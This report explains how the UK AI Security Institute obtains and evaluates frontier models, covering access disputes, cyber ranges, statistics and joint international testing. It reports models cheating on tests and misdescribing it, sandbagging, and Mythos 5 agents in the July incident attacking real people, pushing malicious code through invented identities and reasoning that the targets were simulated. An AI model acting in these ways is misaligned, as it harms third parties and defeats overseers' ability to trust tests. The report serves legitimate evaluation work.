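On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners, but not to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations had the model. The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House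 wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

AISI still had access to at least one American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested before the public release in early September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed both cases when he wrote to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. Kelly quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

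De Zoete also wrote that AISI's relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. This is a more modest aim than testing every important model. If AISI misses one company's model, it can still learn what the newest systems can do by testing a similar one from a competitor, but it will not find dangers specific to the model it missed.

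On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard.

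A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Either US officials finished with GPT-6 Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, or they did not apply the policy consistently.

The same policy may explain the Mythos 5.1 case, but this is uncertain. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the company declined to comment. Its statement about widening access together with the US government makes it likely that officials influenced the decision. UK officials had told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. If the White House was behind the decision, the companies were following a shift in US policy.

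The report came at an awkward time for the UK because Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting a leading role for AISI in AI safety. His officials played down the effect of the request and said the two countries were working closely together.

In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reported him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He named no other model, and Google was not one of the two companies in the Politico report. AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore better evidence that it could still test OpenAI's new models, but neither announcement shows that it ever received Mythos 5.1.

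### What voluntary access secures and where it fails

Voluntary access can work quickly when a developer cooperates. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that AISI published its cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, the UK government wrote to business leaders about the increased risk and what to do about it.

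Developers that take part also get expert testing, and De Mooy notes that companies in the US scheme can advertise that their models completed the government's review. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has less to gain and more reason to stay away, even though the public most needs an independent test of such a model. The Congressional Research Service warns that the US scheme could also miss risks if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or the review is too short.

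In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. After the break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and how confident the government was that developers' own testing before release was robust enough.

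Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies made a further voluntary promise on 29 September to have outside parties assess their safety practices. The assessors will report to a committee of each company's board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The accord therefore does not guarantee that a government institute will see the results or the model.

A legal right to test models would give AISI leverage over a reluctant company, but the September request came from the company's own government. Foreign access to American models already depends partly on diplomacy. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* noted in May that three Japanese banks had reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. If Washington used export controls to forbid a developer from sharing a model abroad, the developer could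 not obey both that ban and a British order to hand the model over. The UK could keep the model off its own market, but AISI still could not test it.

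## How a frontier model is evaluated, step by step

After a developer hands over a model, an institute usually has days or weeks to find out what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AISI in October 2024, describes how that institute uses the time, in a procedure AISI called a work in progress. AISI's 2026 tests of hacking ability broadly follow the same stages and are the best documented example.

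### Three questions about a model

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For this, AISI wants a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide some of the model's abilities.

To find out whether the safeguards hold, testers need the version that customers will get. They try to obtain forbidden help from it, often with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's refusals. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But those figures cover only the attacks in OpenAI's set. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a determined attacker might do better than the figures suggest.

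Models also sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI says its own tests found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This finding and AISI's could both be correct, because the two organisations put the models in different situations. But AISI's result shows that the improvement doesn't hold in every situation.

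### Choosing the model and stating the threat

AISI prioritizes models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It estimates in advance which these will be, based roughly on the amount of computation used in training. The institute conceded that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

A model can also change after its first test. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at another stage of development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the newer checkpoint got better results on the same tests. If an institute tests each model only once, its published results may not apply to the version that people later use.

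The testers next describe how the model could lead to real harm, a step AISI calls risk modelling. They specify the attacker, the attacker's level of skill and where the model would help. In the Mythos Preview test, the imagined attacker already had access to a company's network and directed the model to take it over. If the threat is an inexperienced criminal, AISI writes the prompts as such a person would. Risk modelling often requires secret information about real attackers.

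AISI also wants to define capability thresholds, which are abilities that should trigger protective action, and to decide before a test which results would cross them. Without an agreed threshold, a developer and an institute can look at the same score and disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### Tasks and baselines

Many of AISI's hacking tasks are "capture the flag" challenges. The model has to find a piece of hidden text, the flag, in a target computer system, so a program can check whether the model has found it. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

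Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, where a model must complete a whole sequence of actions. The Decoder described one range, "The Last Ones", as a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts without a login and must complete 32 steps to take over the network. Another range, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI acknowledged that both ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive software of a well-protected network.

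A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so AISI compares each model with people or with earlier models. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of its steps.

Human baselines are often uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its smaller cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Even a measured time depends on how skilled the people were, whether they could search the internet and whether they had a reason to try hard.

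### Elicitation and the test runs

Before the scored runs, testers look for the prompts and settings that bring out a model's full ability. They may train it further on similar tasks. They also build a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools, run commands and recover from errors. AISI does this tuning on a separate set of practice tasks, because tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score.

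AISI admitted in 2024 that it was a long way from getting as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could. A model that completes an attack in testing has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed with a better scaffold.

In the April test on the Cooling Tower range, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections and did not finish. The test therefore showed little about how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

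Launch dates limit how much of this work is possible. AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of testing, and worrying results at one level would trigger the next:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report.
- Standard tests add manual elicitation and some work by outside experts in the field, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests add extensive expert attacks on the model and sometimes studies with human volunteers, and take several weeks.

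This saves time, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the more thorough ones. AISI said it did not yet know how often this would happen.

AISI staff also write and review the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before the model arrives, a practice known as preregistration. This leaves less to do under time pressure and makes it harder to pick whichever measure gives the most striking result.

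Testers have to keep the model contained during the runs. Agents in one of AISI's tests acted against real people, and AISI now restricts internet access more tightly and monitors evaluations in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Scoring

A program can check a captured flag, but open-ended answers need a grader, and AISI often uses another AI model. Experts write a marking scheme, the model applies it, and AISI calibrates the model by comparing its marks with those of human experts.

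On long tasks, AISI also gives credit for partial progress, because a score based only on complete successes could stay at zero until the ability suddenly appeared. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, and did so in 3 of its 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, six more than Opus 4.6. Counting steps thus showed the progress of earlier models before any could finish.

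Testers also need to read the record of what the model did. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag does not prove that the model solved the task as intended.

### What ten runs can show

In May the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the April version. Ten runs of each version are too few on their own to establish that the newer one was better.

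A model does not act the same way in every run, so the share of successful runs is only an estimate of its underlying success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which underlying rates fit the result reasonably well. For *k* successes in *n* runs, with *p = k/n*, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the centre is 0.356 and the limits are 0.248 on either side, so the interval is about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%.

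The two intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, but intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly, and it shows that if the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%.

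The newer version was probably better, however, because it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before, though that is also a small number of runs. By contrast, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones hardly differ. The Decoder gave the result of AISI's first evaluation as 2 of 10, and AISI later reported 3 of 10. A difference of one run could easily be due to chance.

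A 30% success rate can also understate the chance that an attack eventually succeeds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder, but The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alarms.

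The Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation between runs on the same range, so it cannot show whether a model would succeed on a different network. AISI has too few ranges to estimate that, but it has many smaller tasks, for which it uses the bootstrap method. It draws a random sample of the tasks and of the runs on each one, recalculates the result, and repeats this 1,000 times. The spread of these results shows how much the original result depends on the particular tasks and runs.

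AISI uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes at 80% reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

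The evaluation was weaker on the longest tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

### How the computing budget changes the result

AISI limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can read and write in each attempt. A higher limit often raises a model's score because the model can examine more of the system and try another plan when one fails.

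AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so a low budget can make progress between generations look slower than it is. AISI tested this only on cyber tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in other fields.

AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates their time horizons. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that a horizon cannot be calculated. The limit also keeps results comparable over time, though AISI accepts that these results understate what the models can do. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

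A run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Decoder. Many criminal groups could afford more, so an institute's budget is a poor guide to the most an attacker would spend.

At the Opus price, 40 runs would cost about $3,400, so institutes are more likely to run out of time before a launch than money for tokens. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing only where results are not yet precise enough.

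### Zero Energy

The Last Ones soon became too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole range. AISI had already begun to build harder ranges.

The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which AISI used for the results it announced on 1 December 2026. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research networks are separate, and its protections include special workstations for administrators and software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route for an attacker.

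| Model | Successful runs | 95% Wilson interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not calculated | None | None |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts and failed them all, the upper limit of its interval would be about 43%, well below the lower limits for the two Astra models.

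The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours for the attack, but that was the time of its fastest run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that this run cost about $50 and that the median run took almost three times as long. The median is the better guide to how long a typical attempt would take.

The result depended heavily on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. At the same price per token, the $50 run would have used around 22 million. With a limit of 10 million tokens, AISI would probably have recorded no successes for the same model on the same network.

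*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Help Net Security and Mathur) summarised the many caveats AISI listed. Some conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice, and others made it harder.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Public users would face refusals and monitoring |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI system responded to alerts | A capable security team might have stopped the attack |
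| One group of Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier than a network with those features on |
| The systems had only updates from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
| A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended | The models could skip an early stage of the attack |
| The goal was narrow: to recover one administrator's password hash | No evidence about other aims, such as long-term spying |
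| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unlike most companies, but not clearly easier or harder |
| The models had no internet access or human help, and a limited budget | They might have done better with more support |

AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models did original research to solve problems, something AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

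That description fits the models' ability to attack from inside a network but not from outside, because the setup error spared them part of the work an outside attack requires. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions in the next version.

Based on the security practices it commonly encounters, the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A real company with old software and nobody watching for alerts could therefore be an easier target than Zero Energy.

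### Reporting the result

AISI aims to report to the developer before the model's release, while the company can still strengthen its safeguards. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, so AISI must have done several of the 12 runs at once to finish in four days.

Evaluators have to explain in their report what a score means for risk. In this case, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which OpenAI had set itself. AISI had written in 2024 that institutes and developers needed a shared standard for such thresholds and for the safeguards each threshold should require.

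AISI has to decide how much of its method to reveal to developers. They need enough detail to trust a finding and fix the problem, but a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its next model on them. AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers will not keep logs of its tests. In 2024, it was still working out how to inform developers of findings that concern national security.

The government receives the findings as evidence for its own decisions. On cyber risks, AISI works with the NCSC, which turns the results into advice for businesses.

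### Biological and chemical tests

AISI can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but it cannot let anyone build a biological or chemical weapon to test a model's advice. For these weapons, testers use proxies, which are harmless tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skills. They need experts to confirm that success on a proxy is a reasonable sign of the dangerous ability.

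The quickest proxies are written questions, which AISI uses to check whether a model can give instructions, troubleshoot an experiment and coach someone through the work. Experts in the field then question the model more freely, either on the stages of a particular scenario or on a broad goal. These sessions are more realistic, but AISI usually tries each scenario only once, so it learns little about how consistent the model is.

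A human uplift study comes closest to measuring the actual risk. One group of volunteers attempts a safe task with the model, and a comparison group attempts it with existing tools such as internet search. If 40% of the first group succeeded and 25% of the second, for example, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. A model that answers expert questions correctly may still produce little uplift if beginners do not know what to ask it or cannot carry out its advice.

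Such studies are slow, and AISI cannot run one for every model and topic. It uses the studies to learn what level of ability is worrying, then tracks that ability with automated tests. This works only if automated scores continue to predict what people can do with newer models.

Biological tests also cover specialised AI tools, such as models that work with proteins. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether general coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection. In a second study, AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed selected material from the training data. The safeguard was effective, but a user could undo it by training the model further.

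### What others can reproduce

In 2024 AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run many of its evaluations. A researcher can use it to give a model tasks and tools, score the results and keep a full record of each run. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of skills such as coding and reasoning.

Other testers have adopted the Inspect software. AISI says that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave up its own system after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Shared software makes results easier to compare because fewer differences come from how each organisation set up its tests.

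Testing powerful agents also requires secure computers and a way to control costs. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, explains how to build this infrastructure and links to the code where AISI has made it public. It has five parts:

- Evaluate covers the design and running of repeatable tests.
- Isolate covers the containment of a model that runs untrusted code.
- Connect covers access to developers' models, with records of use and spending.
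- Run covers the computers and data that researchers work with.
- Scale covers the large computing systems needed to host the biggest open-weight models.

A university could use these tools to repeat a public test on an open-weight model and check the published score. To reproduce the Zero Energy result, it would also need the range and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards. Outsiders can inspect much of AISI's method, but they depend on AISI's account for its most important findings.

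## When tests mislead or cause harm

A test can make a model look more or less capable than it is, and a badly contained test can harm uninvolved people. Models cheat, testers fail to bring out the models' full ability, and simulated networks differ from real ones. A model may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Cheating

In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had examined for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which allowed hacking only within set limits. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

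AISI used another language model to find the cheating. This monitor read the full record of reasoning and actions in each run and marked any step that broke the rules. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, and estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cheating rates over 475 runs of each model.

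| Model | Developer | Runs with detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Together these rates come to about one run in nine. AISI treats them as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. It also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the true rates for those two models could be further above the detected rates.

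More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that a developer's training methods have a large influence on cheating. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models, which fits that conclusion, but two developers are too few to establish it.

Some models searched the internet for published solutions. Others attacked machines that were not part of the task or probed the test software for the answer. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

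AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not admit it consistently, and they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, perhaps sometimes because they had misunderstood the rules. The chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, was not a reliable guide either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. Some considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

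For now, AISI staff check for cheating by manually reviewing records of what the models did before publishing any capability result. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated a published score, but they could have missed cheating that the monitor also missed. Reviewing also takes time, which is scarce before a launch. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely. Training models not to cheat would be a better solution, but the behaviour had been known for more than a year by the time of the study, and AISI doubts that it will be easy to remove.

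### Weak elicitation and short tests

Cheating usually makes a model look too capable. Weak elicitation makes it look less capable than it is, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hid its hacking skill this way would score low even if testers gave it every tool and plenty of time. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

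Short tests miss behaviour as well as ability. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour alignment review before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The company was most worried about long tasks on connected networks, which were hard to test thoroughly in 24 hours.

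The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. A government tester usually has more than 24 hours, but it knows the model less well than the developer does and cannot observe the model in use inside the company. It would therefore benefit from continued access after launch and from the developer's incident records.

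### Simulations and the real world

If a model solves 60% of a random sample of hacking tasks, testers can estimate how it would do on the rest of the set. They have much less basis for predicting its success against a hospital's network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. A test can overestimate or underestimate a model's ability elsewhere, as the conditions of the Zero Energy test illustrate. Testing on several ranges reduces the problem, though each is expensive to build.

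Sometimes a supposed simulation is connected to the real world. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems, and it later disclosed a fourth. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

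OpenAI had a similar case in a test run by the security company Irregular. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in a single test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed anything until the company told them, so testers cannot rely on victims to report problems. The SC Media commentary proposes that evaluators record the exact configuration of every run. If someone discovered a fault three months later, the evaluators could work out which results it affected and whom to warn.

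### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI also had an incident during a test that July, but it had given the models internet access deliberately. It wanted them to have the resources of a human attacker, and it had switched off their cyber safeguards for the same reason. The test compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none in the 44 runs of the other five models.

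Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Because the runs influenced one another, the count of 9 in 43 is correct but is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this when working alone.

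AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation with a tool designed to catch such actions in real time.

The agents were trying to complete their task, and AISI listed several conditions that contributed to their behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents in other runs went out of bounds even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

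AISI had also seen a warning. The cheating study, published a week before the alarm, described another test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened the security of those systems. Those changes did not protect the people outside AISI whom the agents turned to in the July incident.

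### The pause and the new security rules

After the incident AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had made three changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, and tighter network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Live monitoring can flag or block an action outside the task while the test is running.
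- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

Some of this makes the tests less realistic. A criminal can use the internet freely, so a model tested without it, as on Zero Energy, may do worse than it would in a real attack. AISI wants to keep its tests as realistic as it can by using controls that allow some connections and block others.

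The work was unfinished in October. AISI called it a first phase, and some testing had not yet resumed. AISI had also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. That search covers close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In August, AISI was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR.

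A government tester needs strict security rules because it works with more dangerous versions of models than the public gets. Once the developer's safeguards are off, the tester's own precautions are the main protection for everyone else. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after the incident that detecting a problem once it has happened "will not be enough", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Weak security also reduces the time available for testing. AISI's pause overlapped with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and it might have missed that model if it had stopped all its work.

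### Models that recognise a test

In August AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. If the model thought they were simulated, the incident might reveal little about how it treats real people. The reverse problem is at least as serious, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Agents can learn a surprising amount about where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

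AISI published an inquiry into the July incident on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that they gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would cause harm.

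As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked as often as before. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The Indian Express reports that the model's faulty arguments never led it to conclude that a target was real. Simple confusion would probably have produced mistakes in both directions. AISI called the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's arguments were biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

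One weakness in the evidence is that the people in the rebuilt test really were simulated, so Mythos 5 may have picked up clues that the researchers did not intend and reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. But that cannot explain what happened in July, when the people were real, or the cases in which the model said the attack would do real harm.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in its record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% applies only to that point, where the model's earlier steps had already led it close to the attack. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged such behaviour immediately. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in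 models from other developers.

The inquiry's main advice to evaluators is to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing to such a remark. The advice also matters for monitoring, because a monitor that trusts the model's stated reasons could accept a false excuse.

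Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training should also improve behaviour in ordinary use, but awareness of being tested might not. A good score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so evaluators can make tests harder to recognise and compare the results with monitored behaviour after release.

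A passed test is evidence about one version of a model under the conditions of that test. If a customer gives the model internet access that the testers withheld, for example, the result may no longer apply.

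## Joint testing and shared methods between countries

Two institutes can test the same model and get different results if they use different prompts, computing budgets or scoring rules. Ten governments and institutions work to reduce such differences through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the announcement in Seoul. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement, according to CFG, but are not members in their own right.

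The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as a "forum" with four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It contains no binding duties. Members plan to share the results of their own tests "as appropriate", so each one decides what the others see. The network can organise joint tests and publish recommendations, but it cannot require developers to hand over models or members to accept each other's findings.

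The members changed the network's name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official reason, which was that the network's priorities had evolved and measurement had to keep pace with AI. The legal news service MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. Both the UK and the US had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year, so the new name probably reflects the same political shift. It also describes a narrower purpose, since the founding members had promised to suggest solutions to the risks of AI and the network now concentrates on measuring what AI can do.

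### Three joint exercises

The network held its first joint testing exercise in San Francisco in November 2024 and its second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission. Members learned from the early exercises that small changes in method can greatly affect a result, as AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports.

In the second exercise, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and every other member except the US took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers. After feedback from that round, the organisers kept the AI's verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheets to avoid influencing the reviewers.

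The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The network published the results in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants and again omits the US, although the cyber tests used software from the US centre. The members did not name the models and said their main aim was to improve test methods.

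| | Data leaks and fraud | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | UK |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |
| Agents | Model A (closed) and Model B (smaller, open-weight) | Models E and F (both open) |
| Languages | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu | Not compared |
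| Tasks | 156 in each language | 40 from the Cybench collection and 79 from Intercode |

Canada and Kenya helped analyse the cyber results, and members including Canada, Kenya and Japan translated tasks and reviewed the agents' work.

#### Data leaks and fraud

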